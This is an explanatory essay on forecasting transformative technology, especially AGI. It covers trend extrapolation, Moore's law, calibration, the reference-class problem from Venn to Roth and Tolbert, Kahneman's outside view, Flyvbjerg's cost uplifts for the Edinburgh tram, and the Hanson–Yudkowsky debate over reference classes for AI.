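# Forecasting transformative technology from past experience: reference classes and the limits of extrapolation

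## Two ways of using the past to forecast technology

Technology forecasters try to estimate which technologies people will develop, when, and with what effect. Most of their work concerns ordinary matters such as next year's computer chips. A smaller part concerns inventions that might change human life as deeply as farming or the steam engine did, above all advanced artificial intelligence (AI). For both kinds of forecast, they mostly use the past in one of two ways.

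One way to forecast from the past is to count how often an outcome occurred in similar cases. A commuter who wonders whether tomorrow's 8:15 train will be late can look back over the last 50 working days, find that it was late on 10 of them, and put the chance at about one in five, without knowing what causes the delays. Forecasters call the set of past cases a reference class, and the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred the base rate.

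The other way is to extrapolate, which means taking a series of measurements of one thing and extending the pattern past the last of them. A candle that was 20 centimetres tall at six in the evening, 18 at seven and 16 at eight will go out at four in the morning if it keeps burning at that rate. In *Are we “trending toward” transformative AI?*, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky notes that anyone who wants to know when world population will reach 10 billion can project the existing trend. He rates extending a long-running trend among the better ways to make a forecast.

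Both methods require the forecaster to judge whether the past is similar enough to the period being forecast. If the railway changed its timetable last week, the commuter has counted the wrong 50 days. If the candle is thicker at the base, it will outlast the estimate. The forecaster can't detect these problems from the count or the measurements alone, and has to know something about trains or candles.

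### Transformative technology and AGI

A transformative technology is one that changes human life about as much as the agricultural or the industrial revolution did. This definition is adapted from one written for AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) applied the term to AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" those two revolutions. Karnofsky also offered conditions that would be easier to check. For instance, AI would probably qualify if it could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.

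This is a very high bar, and readers tend to underestimate it. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around any other event on the chart, including the Black Death and the two world wars. Muehlhauser drew the chart because people kept confusing transformative AI with a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something far smaller.

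Other writers use "transformative" more loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) separates three levels of practically irreversible change. Nuclear weapons count as "narrowly transformative" because they transformed a single domain, warfare. Electricity and the internal combustion engine count as "transformative" because they affected most areas of life. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions were "radically transformative", the level that matches Karnofsky's definition. The number of past cases depends on the level chosen. There are only two in roughly 10,000 years at the top level, but five technological transformations since 1770, from coal power to the internet, if the threshold is lowered to the level of electricity.

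Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. The term describes what a machine can do, whereas "transformative" describes its effect on the world. An AI system that was good only at scientific research might transform the world without being general, and a general system might change little if it cost too much to run.

People often use the term AGI to mean different things. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition as not truly general, partly because it leaves out physical tasks such as walking. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues chose a well-educated adult as the standard and scored AI systems on ten equally weighted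 cognitive abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on long-term storage of new memories. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar claim. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

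The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers, which Karnofsky discusses, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was about 2061. A random subset answered a question about the full automation of all occupations instead, and their median was about 2138. The first development should quickly lead to the second, so the gap of almost 80 years is hard to explain unless, as Karnofsky supposes, the respondents had not thought very hard.

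### Growth rates, doubling times and Moore's law

Many technological trends are trends in percentages. A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a unit of time, usually a year. When that percentage stays constant the growth is exponential, and the quantity always takes the same time to double, however large it has become. If a quantity starts at N₀ and grows at a rate r per year, its size after t years is

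N(t) = N₀ × (1 + r)^t

and its doubling time is

T = log 2 / log(1 + r).

Growth of 7% a year gives a doubling time of about ten years, 41% gives about two years, and 100% gives exactly one.

Exponential growth is hard to read on an ordinary chart, where the curve hugs the bottom for most of its length and then shoots upwards. A logarithmic scale spaces numbers by their ratios, so that the distance from 1,000 to 10,000 is the same as the distance from 10,000 to 100,000. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the first formula shows what happens to the curve:

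log N(t) = log N₀ + t × log(1 + r).

This is the equation of a straight line with slope log(1 + r). Constant percentage growth therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and faster growth gives a steeper line. A forecaster can extend the line with a ruler.

Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made a forecast by extending a past trend. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points, covering 1959 to 1964, that showed how many components an integrated circuit (a chip) held when the cost per component was lowest. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) put that number at about 50 and reported that it had doubled roughly every year. Moore saw no reason why the rate should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975.

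Moore (1975) returned to the trend in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* to examine what had produced it. Under the yearly doubling rule, chip complexity should have grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Moore attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and a factor of about 32 to finer lines on them, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from better device and circuit designs that left less of the chip's surface unused. Moore judged that chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, but that better designs could add perhaps one more factor of four. Moore therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

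People now use "Moore's law" to mean that revised rate, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) stresses that this is an observed regularity, not a law of nature. The regularity has lasted for decades. Our World in Data's *Moore’s law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. That is about a 25-million-fold increase, or 24.6 doublings in 50 years, which averages one every 2.03 years.

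Our World in Data credits the two-year doubling rate to Moore's work of 1965, but the 1965 article predicted a doubling every year. If that rate had held from 1971 onwards, the average microprocessor of 2021 would have had about 45 million times as many transistors as it did. The two-year rate that lasted was a correction, which Moore found by examining the causes of the trend and could not have found just by extending the line.

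### Probability forecasts and calibration

Giving probabilities for several dates tells the reader more than naming a single year. Karnofsky gave a chance of more than 10% that AI able to automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress would exist by 2036, about 50% by 2060, and about two-thirds by 2100. Such forecasts are harder to mark right or wrong. If no such AI exists by 2036, that won't show the first forecast was wrong, because it allowed for an almost 90% chance of that outcome.

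The usual test is calibration, which is measured over many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If a weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on 100 different days, rain on 28 or 33 of them is a good result and rain on 60 is a bad one. But calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone could announce 30% every morning and be almost perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

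The first arrival of transformative AI would be a single event, so nobody can test a forecaster's calibration on that question alone. The best available substitute is the forecaster's record on other questions, which may be easier or different. Karnofsky admits he has no clearly relevant track record of forecasts on similar topics.

### Hume's problem of induction

Good calibration in the past is a form of past experience, and the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in 1739 what justifies relying on past experience. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, explains the argument with Hume's own example of bread. Every loaf of a certain appearance has nourished the people who ate it, so they expect the next one to do so too. This expectation assumes that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot prove that assumption, because it is not contradictory to suppose that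 nature might change and the next loaf be poisonous. Experience cannot prove it either, because inferring that nature will stay uniform from its uniformity so far already relies on the assumption. Hume concluded that people expect the future to resemble the past out of custom, not reason. Philosophers have since proposed many answers, some of which aim to show only that the next loaf will probably nourish, and a significant number of philosophers think the problem has no solution.

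Every forecast from past cases or trends therefore assumes that the future will resemble the past in the respects that matter. Hume's doubt applies equally to tomorrow's sunrise and next year's chips, so it gives no reason to trust one forecast less than another. The practical difficulty is identifying the respects that matter. Hume wrote of expecting similar effects from objects that are "in appearance, similar", and appearances can mislead. In 1975, Moore's chart made the coming decade look like a continuation of the one before, but the chart did not show that designers had nearly run out of idle chip space to remove.

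### Why transformative technology is a hard case

The only precedents are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and the agricultural one took place mostly before recorded history. Both are poor matches for a forecast about a single invention, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any one technology brought about change on such a scale. Clusters of technologies and other social factors seem to have caused it together. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that AI may be more like a cluster than a single technology, which would make the comparison somewhat fairer.

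Someone who forecasts transformative AI may also wait decades to learn whether the forecast was accurate. A weather forecaster finds out within days, and an election forecaster finds out within months and can learn from hundreds of polls and the results of earlier elections.

It is also not obvious what to measure. There is no number for how transformative AI has become, as there is for world population, and Karnofsky reports that AI researchers disagree radically about which systems are even impressive. He suggests tracking an underlying quantity instead. Water at 66°C has no bubbles in it, yet a person who has watched it warm from 21°C can predict that it will boil. In January 2020 there were few cases of COVID-19, but case numbers were growing exponentially, and some people extrapolated from them to a global emergency. This approach is sound when somebody knows how the measured quantity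 leads to the event. Water boils at 100°C, and a given number of infections will fill a given number of hospital beds. Researchers can measure the size and cost of AI systems, but nobody has established what size or cost would make them transformative.

The technology may also change the process that produced the trend. Moore's law describes what engineers achieved with human minds and working hours. If machines take over much of the inventing, the old rate of progress may be a poor guide to the new one. Something similar happened in the industrial revolution, which the economic historian Joel Mokyr, quoted by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, describes as a phase transition "in which the old parameters no longer hold". A forecaster who had extended the economic growth of earlier centuries would have failed to predict it.

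In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence by 2030 because computer hardware was steadily improving, and he argued that existing models of the future would fail once it arrived. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that the same trend was part of an exponential curve that followed a law and would continue past that point, so people could still say meaningful things about what came afterward.

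## The reference-class problem

Vinge and Kurzweil disagreed about how far the trend in computer hardware could guide a forecaster. People who count past cases face a similar disagreement, because they must first decide which cases to count. The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty by asking how likely John Smith, a 50-year-old man, is to live to 61.

Suppose John Smith is 50, and eight in ten men of that age live another eleven years. His chance of doing so seems to be 80%. But he is also English and has tuberculosis, and each of these facts, like his countless other attributes, puts him in another class with its own survival rate. Venn invented figures to show how much these rates can differ. In his example, 98 in 100 men aged 30 live another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India do, and only 20 in 100 men with cancer. A man of 30 who lives in India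 and has cancer belongs to all three classes, and Venn saw no logical ground for calling any one of them the right one.

The reference-class problem, as philosophers call it, is that one event may belong to many classes, "from which different probabilities will result". Hans Reichenbach, a German-born philosopher of science, stated it this way in 1949, as quoted in *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014). The problem was serious for him because he thought a probability was a frequency within a class, and a single event, such as one person's death, has no frequency.

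### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Venn had already given much the same advice. For John Smith, that means narrowing the class from men aged 50 to consumptive men aged 50, then to consumptive Englishmen aged 50, and stopping when there are too few records. Each added attribute makes the members of the class more like John Smith but leaves fewer of them to count.

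Statisticians can put a number on part of this trade-off. If someone estimates a rate p from n independent cases, the typical error due to chance alone is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

An 80% survival rate among 10,000 men has a typical sampling error of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 11 points for a 60% rate among 20 consumptive Englishmen. These figures leave out the error that comes from counting men who differ from John Smith in some important way. The narrowest class contains only Smith, so its survival rate is either 0% or 100%, and nobody will know which until he dies or turns 61.

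In 2007, the philosopher Alan Hájek objected that "reliable" is vague. A clerk who accepts 20 records would put John Smith's chance of reaching 61 at 60%, a clerk who insists on 1,000 might fall back on 80%, and both would be following the rule. The rule also makes the answer depend on record-keeping. If a fire destroyed the files on consumptives, John Smith's chance would rise to 80% even though his health hadn't changed.

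### Classes that overlap

Hájek's other objection was that narrowness cannot rank every pair of classes. One class is narrower than another if it lies wholly inside the other, as the class of consumptive men lies inside the class of men. But some Englishmen are not consumptive and some consumptives are not English, so neither class is narrower than the other.

Venn also gave an example of this. Suppose that living on the island of Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and helps nine out of ten consumptives, and that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, is deciding whether to move there. Both figures can be correct, but together they don't narrow down his chances of benefiting at all. Imagine that 1,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives have moved to Madeira, and that 50 people belong to both groups. The table shows two possible outcomes.

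| Group | If Madeira harmed all 50 English consumptives | If Madeira helped all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Other English people harmed | 850 of 950 | 900 of 950 |
| All English people harmed | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Other consumptives helped | 900 of 950 | 850 of 950 |
| All consumptives helped | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |

The published rates are the same in both columns, but the move is disastrous for people like John Smith in one and good for them in the other. Venn thought that in practice a doctor would use the figures for consumptives, because a man's lungs probably affect his health more than his birthplace does. That choice is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of the causes of illness that can't be obtained from the two rates.

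Reichenbach's advice for these cases was to collect data on the overlap. Sometimes we already have those data. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only spectator who was both a scout and a Canadian. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if he counts as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. Roth and Tolbert present this as an instance of the problem, but the head counts show that Alfred paid, which the three percentages alone could not. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers if none of them were both. Only ten people paid, so one payer must have been both, and Alfred is the only person who was.

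What if nobody can get data on the overlap? Reichenbach thought that no inference was possible, and Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, disagrees. Thorn's example is Robert, who lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor. Of the residents of south-facing flats, 60% own a car, and of the residents of the third floor, 40% do. Thorn forms every pair of one resident from each class, then keeps only the pairs in which both people own a car or neither does. Robert paired with himself is one of these. If the two rates are r₁ and r₂, the share of the remaining pairs who own cars is

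r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)).

This comes to 50% for Robert and also for John Smith in Madeira, where the rates of harm are 90% and 10%.

Someone who knows nothing else may reasonably assume an even chance, but the true rate of harm among English consumptives could be anything from 0% to 100%. The formula also treats the two classes as separate pieces of evidence, so two rates of 80% combine to give 94%. If most of the south-facing flats were on the third floor, the two rates would largely describe the same people, and the formula would count them twice.

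### Hájek's two problems

Hájek divided the reference-class problem into a metaphysical problem and an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what the probability that John Smith will reach 61 actually is. The epistemological problem is which probability someone should use when they have to act, such as an insurer setting Smith's premium.

It is tempting to blame the metaphysical problem on Reichenbach's view that probabilities are frequencies, and to adopt another theory of probability. Hájek argued that the main rivals have the same problem:

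- **Classical theory:** A probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens. But people can divide up the cases in different ways. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and nothing else is known about them. The chance that a cube's edge is no longer than 1 cm is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely. It is 1/4 if all face areas are equally likely, and 1/8 if all volumes are.
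- **Logical theory:** A probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a conclusion. John Smith's age and nationality support one figure, and his age and illness support another.
- **Propensity theory:** A probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. Someone still has to decide which features of John Smith and his surroundings belong to the set-up.
- **Subjectivist theory:** A probability is a person's degree of belief. If the theory requires beliefs to match known frequencies, the believer has to choose a class.

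Some accounts of probability avoid the reference-class problem. A subjectivist, for example, can require only that a person's beliefs obey the rules of probability, which doesn't involve choosing a class. But then one person may give John Smith a 1% chance and another 99%, and neither has made a mistake. Hájek called accounts of this kind "no-theory" theories, because they leave unclear why anyone should use probabilities as a guide.

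Hájek's own proposal was to treat conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually start from unconditional probabilities and define the probability of A given B as

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Hájek instead treated conditional probability, P(A | B), as basic. On this view, asking for the probability that John Smith will reach 61 is like asking how far away Leeds is without saying from where. The probability is 80% given that he is a man of 50, and lower given that he is a man of 50 with tuberculosis. Both figures can be correct because they are conditional on different descriptions of him, so the metaphysical problem goes away.

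The epistemological problem remains, as Hájek conceded. The insurer can charge John Smith only one premium. It has no statistics from which to estimate the probability given everything it knows about him, because no other customer matches him in every respect, so it has to decide which of the known facts to ignore.

### Goodman's grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a related puzzle in the properties that people project from past cases to new ones. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone first examines it before a certain date, such as 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two rules give different predictions for an emerald that a miner digs up in 2031, which will be blue if all emeralds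 are grue.

Goodman argued that "grue" seems like an artificial word with a date hidden in it only because we start with "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" mean blue if first examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if first examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so to them "green" would be the word with a hidden date. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) states that learning by induction requires a distinction between projectible and non-projectible predicates. Goodman based this distinction on past use, since people have projected "green" successfully many times and nobody has done so with "grue".

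Goodman's puzzle applies to trends as well as to emeralds. Moore's five data points from 1959 to 1964 fitted two rules equally well: that chip complexity doubles every year, and that it doubles every year until the late 1970s and every two years after that. The second rule contains a date, as the definition of "grue" does, yet it proved much closer to the truth. Goodman's test of how often a term has been used in past predictions offers little help with a word like "transformative", because forecasters have had few chances to use it that way.

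### Many predictions at once

Insurance companies do well despite the reference-class problem. Venn pointed out that an insurer could price John Smith's policy from either the English table or the consumptive table and come out right in the long run, because its profits depend on averages over many customers. In practice, though, English consumptives would soon notice which table was cheaper and all apply under that one, which would change the death rates in both.

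Roth and Tolbert show another way that large numbers of predictions help. A hospital might have two statistical models that each estimate every patient's probability of being readmitted within 12 weeks. For each class of patients that the hospital has checked, such as women or people over 70, each model's average prediction is close to the share who were readmitted. The models can still disagree about a great many individual patients.

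Roth and Tolbert propose treating the patients on whom the models disagree as a new reference class. Suppose the first model gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% chance of returning and the second gives them 10%. The hospital then counts how many returned. If 280 did, the second model was off by 18 points. If 200 did, both were off by 10. Whatever the count, at least one model is off by 10 points or more, so the hospital can correct it and look for the next group on which the two disagree.

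Each correction reduces the model's average squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. The two resulting models are at least as accurate as before and give similar predictions for almost everyone. In Roth and Tolbert's example, getting the models to agree to within five percentage points on 95% of patients takes about 34,000 patient records, ignoring constant factors.

This is an advance for hospitals and insurers, who no longer have to choose arbitrarily between two equally good models. It does not give any one patient a uniquely correct probability, and Roth and Tolbert say that the problem remains for individual predictions. The method also assumes that the records are a fair sample of the patients whose futures the hospital wants to predict. If a new drug changed how patients recover, the old records could lead both models to nearly the same wrong answer.

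### Why a transformative technology is a single case

John Smith will die only once, but an insurer has records of thousands of similar men and sells policies to thousands more. The first arrival of AGI is also a one-time event, but a forecaster who expects it to be transformative has only two precedents, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. With two cases, the error formula gives a typical error of 35 percentage points when the true rate is 50%, even if both are good comparisons.

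Suppose one forecaster compares AI with earlier inventions and puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 10%, while another picks different inventions and arrives at 50%. Under Roth and Tolbert's method, they would collect the cases on which they disagree and count the outcomes. But here they have only one case, and either outcome would be compatible with both forecasts. The outcome would also come too late to help anyone who had to prepare.

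The forecasters could get more cases by lowering the bar. Including technologies on the level of electricity would add only a few, while including ordinary inventions would add hundreds. Venn faced the same trade-off, but he could settle on a large class of people fairly similar to John Smith. For AGI, the large classes consist mostly of things very unlike it, which is one reason people still dispute which class AI belongs to.

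Relying on a forecaster's calibration on other questions does not avoid the problem, because those questions are also a reference class, and a forecast of AGI may not belong in it. Venn could prefer the table for consumptives because doctors already knew that lungs matter more than birthplace. A forecaster choosing a class for AGI needs similar knowledge of what makes a technology transformative, which is hard to get from so few past examples.

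## The outside view and the conditions under which it works

People often make forecasts without using a reference class, even when someone in the group knows of a good one. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team in Israel writing a high-school textbook on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, as Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, everyone privately wrote down how much longer the draft would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team as slightly below average.

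Fox's estimate had been about as hopeful as everyone else's. He knew the history of the other teams but hadn't connected it with this one until Kahneman asked. The team carried on regardless and finished eight years later, and the textbook was never used.

The team's first estimates were an inside view because they came from the details of the project, such as the number of chapters left to write. Fox's second answer was an outside view, which starts from the outcomes of similar cases. Kahneman calls its close match with the actual eight years "surely a fluke". Fox was recalling only a few teams, but even this rough evidence was enough to show that two years was unrealistic.

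### The planning fallacy

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) introduced the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even when they know that their earlier projects ran late. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but people also do it when lateness carries a penalty. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people underestimate because a plan can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely. If a builder faces ten independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of causing a delay, the chance of at least one delay is about 40%. Buehler and colleagues (1994) describe the fallacy as pessimism about plans in general combined with optimism about the current one.

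Kahneman and Tversky didn't want forecasters to throw the inside view away. They proposed moving it towards the average of the reference class, by an amount that depends on how well such forecasts have done before. If m is the class average, x is the expert's own estimate and ρ is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes, the corrected forecast is

m + ρ(x − m).

Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, when similar novels sell 4,000 on average. The editor can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky roughly estimate ρ by doubling this rate and subtracting one, which gives 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. An editor who did no better than chance would have a ρ of zero and should forecast 4,000 for every book.

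They had not yet tested this procedure systematically, and they thought some problems were "essentially unique", such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia. For these, an expert would have to rely on the particulars of the case. Sometimes, though, changing the question produces a usable reference class. The cost of developing a novel product may have no good comparison, but the percentage by which such products exceed their budgets often does. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), however, Kahneman and Lovallo argued that decision makers are too ready to treat their problems as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past.

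### Flyvbjerg's method and the Edinburgh tram

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure for budgeting large projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, sets out three steps:

1. Choose a class of completed projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Find out how far each project exceeded its budget, and work out what share of them stayed within any given overrun.
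3. Place the new project in that distribution and add a percentage, called an uplift, to its estimated cost.

The size of the uplift depends on how much risk the funder will accept. In Flyvbjerg's class of 46 rail projects, half stayed within an overrun of 40%, and four-fifths stayed within 57%. A city that wants an 80% chance of keeping to its budget for a new railway should therefore multiply its cost estimate by 1.57. Flyvbjerg allows a smaller uplift only if the managers have evidence that they estimate costs better than their predecessors.

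Flyvbjerg dates the first practical use of these uplifts to October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed plans for Line 2 of a new tram system in Edinburgh. The promoter had added 25% for contingencies and optimism to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts to the same base cost and got £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. It warned that even these figures were probably low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at a later stage of planning.

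The tram's planners made a different choice the following year. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, found that the planners had classified the tram as "standard civil engineering", a class that contained just three projects in their data, all of them roads. They then cut the recommended uplift from 44% to 24% on the grounds that they were managing the risks well. By 2007 they had replaced the uplift entirely with their own analysis of the project's risks, which gave a 90% chance that a 15% allowance would be enough.

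By then the plan was for a line from the airport to Newhaven, in the north of the city, so nobody can check Arup's figures for Line 2 against a final cost. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Consequences*, councillors expected the whole new line to cost £545 million. Forster (2017), in *The Edinburgh tram*, reports that the line cost £230 million more than budgeted, opened three years late and was about three miles shorter than planned.

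| Forecast or outcome | Route | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter, 2004 | Line 2 | £320 million |
| Arup, 2004, even chance | Line 2 | £357 million |
| Arup, 2004, 80% chance | Line 2 | £400 million |
| Final business case, 2007 | Airport to Newhaven | £498 million |
| Budget, 2008 | Airport to Newhaven | £545 million |
| Outcome | Airport to city centre | About £775 million |

The 2007 figure included a base estimate of £449 million. Applying the rail uplifts of 40% and 57% would have raised that to £629 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £705 million for an 80% chance, both far more than the city had. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the actual overrun at 52% after inflation, which is between the two uplifts, so the result was bad but not unusual for a rail project.

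One tram line can't establish that the method is accurate, and Flyvbjerg was judging a project that had neglected uplifts he helped to devise. Researchers also disagree about why projects go over budget. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate understatement, but *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (Forster, 2018) describes the work of critics who think these explanations are overplayed. A forecaster can use the record of past overruns without settling that dispute. But if planners understate costs to win funding, they also have a motive to choose a reference class with low overruns.

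### Hanson and Yudkowsky on unprecedented technology

Edinburgh's planners had never built a tram line like this one, but other cities had. Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view helps most with projects like this, which are new to their planners but use well-known technology. He concedes that the right reference class is harder to find when the technology is new.

The economist Robin Hanson wanted to use the outside view to forecast technology too. In October 2005, on a mailing list for futurists, he asked whether people expect technology to change too quickly because they imagine how an invention will come about instead of checking how long similar inventions took (Hanson, 2005, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an outside view needs cases that are almost like repeated tosses of one coin (Yudkowsky, 2005). Other school curricula had come close to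 this for Kahneman's team, but Yudkowsky thought no past invention was similar enough to AI. He did not think an inside view could give a date for AI either.

Hanson suggested a class anyway, made up of events that someone had predicted while insisting that nothing like them had ever happened. Researchers could count how many of these events occurred and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson must have had a good idea of what the count would show when he proposed the class. Nobody had compiled a list of such predictions, so whoever did the counting would also decide what to include. Hanson agreed that leaving out cases because of their effect on the answer could bias it. But he thought inside views were so often bad that even a crude outside view would usually be an improvement.

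Hanson later offered a rule for choosing between comparisons, which Muehlhauser (2013) quotes in *Model Combination and Adjustment*. Hanson argued that because theories about distant matters are easy to invent and hard to test, people should rely on concepts that have already proved useful for things nearby. By this rule, an economist might apply to AI the ideas that explain past economic growth, but should distrust an idea coined solely to describe superintelligent machines. In *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson calls the use of untested concepts his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

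Yudkowsky doubted that a concept tested on one process would carry over to another with different causes. *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) makes the case through an imaginary debate with Plato, who argues that the dead must return to life because sleepers wake. His opponent asks why life should not resemble a candle, which burns out and stays out. Yudkowsky also gave the example of the Moon landing, where engineers had no earlier landings to count but understood the parts of their spacecraft well enough to calculate what the whole would do. When a process is both new and poorly understood, he recommended reasoning about its causes and drawing only loose conclusions, where the evidence strongly favors one side. In the debate, Plato reasonably replies that a poor outside view may still be the best estimate anyone has.

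The dispute returned in 2010 on the web forum LessWrong. *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, by a user called taw, put the Singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky responded by putting taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, also with a success rate of zero. He called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he pointed out that Hanson had used past jumps in economic growth as the class and reached a very different forecast from taw's. Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works when a dozen past cases differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other. For forecasts 20 years ahead, he thought picking one class out of a hundred amounted to assuming the conclusion.

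Another user, Larks, gave examples of long-range outside views that would have succeeded. People have repeatedly feared that coal or food was about to run out, yet anyone who looked at other 20-year periods since 1800 would have correctly expected the economy to keep growing by 2–3% a year. Yudkowsky suspected that these examples were cherry-picked and asked how the method would have handled nuclear weapons, powered flight or the Moon landing. Larks answered that none of them had changed the growth trend. That is a fair defence of using the method to forecast total output, but a transformative technology might change the trend. By starting in 1800, Larks also left out the much slower growth of earlier centuries, which provides most of the evidence that such trends can change.

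Hanson responded to the charge of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that supports its own forecast, by saying he had never claimed there was one true comparison. He preferred categories that a substantial community of researchers had found useful on related problems. This rules out categories invented for a particular argument, but economists, historians of technology and evolutionary biologists all have well-tested categories, which can give different forecasts for AI.

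### What people mean by "outside view"

By 2021 people were using "outside view" for much more than counting similar cases. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed the practices he had heard called by that name, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to expert surveys or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounded like science fiction. His list for "inside view" was just as mixed, and one model of when transformative AI would arrive appeared on both.

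Kokotajlo worried that these practices gain credibility from the evidence for reference classes. Someone who says that AGI soon is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset, or may just find the idea strange. He proposed dropping both terms and naming the specific practice instead, such as "trend extrapolation", "deference" or "intuition". He reserved "reference class forecasting" for cases with a good sample and close similarity, and used "analogy" for looser comparisons. By that standard, taw and Hanson both offered analogies.

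A later reviewer of the essay replied that people misuse many good terms, and that asking speakers what they mean is better than banning the words. Kokotajlo found this milder proposal sensible but stood by his own. Either proposal would have helped in the dispute over AI, because both make people state which past cases they are using, if any.

### Causal models and combinations of classes

Armstrong (2017) argues in *The Outside View isn't magic* that people no longer need to argue over reference classes once they understand the process well enough. Suppose a minister rewards schools for higher test scores. Anyone who has seen other targets backfire can predict that scores will rise more than learning does. Someone who also knows that this happens because schools can raise scores without teaching better can predict when a target will be safe, which nobody could learn from the record of failed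 targets alone. For example, a central bank can safely aim to raise national output because no single shoe factory gains by faking its sales to influence the bank.

A partial understanding of causes is less reliable. Muehlhauser's example is the serial speed of computer chips, or how fast they carry out one step after another. It rose for decades, then stalled in about 2004 because faster chips used too much power and gave off too much heat. Physics gave forecasters a reason to expect the stall, even though the past trend pointed to further increases. One reader suspected that this was clear only in hindsight. But a researcher on another of Muehlhauser's projects, who was studying the chip industry's own forecasts, reported that they had included accurately timed warnings of the problem well in advance. Yet the 2001 to 2005 editions still projected speeds that were far too high, although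 the industry described these as targets. The engineers knew what might end the trend, but the researcher found no one who had firmly predicted that it would end.

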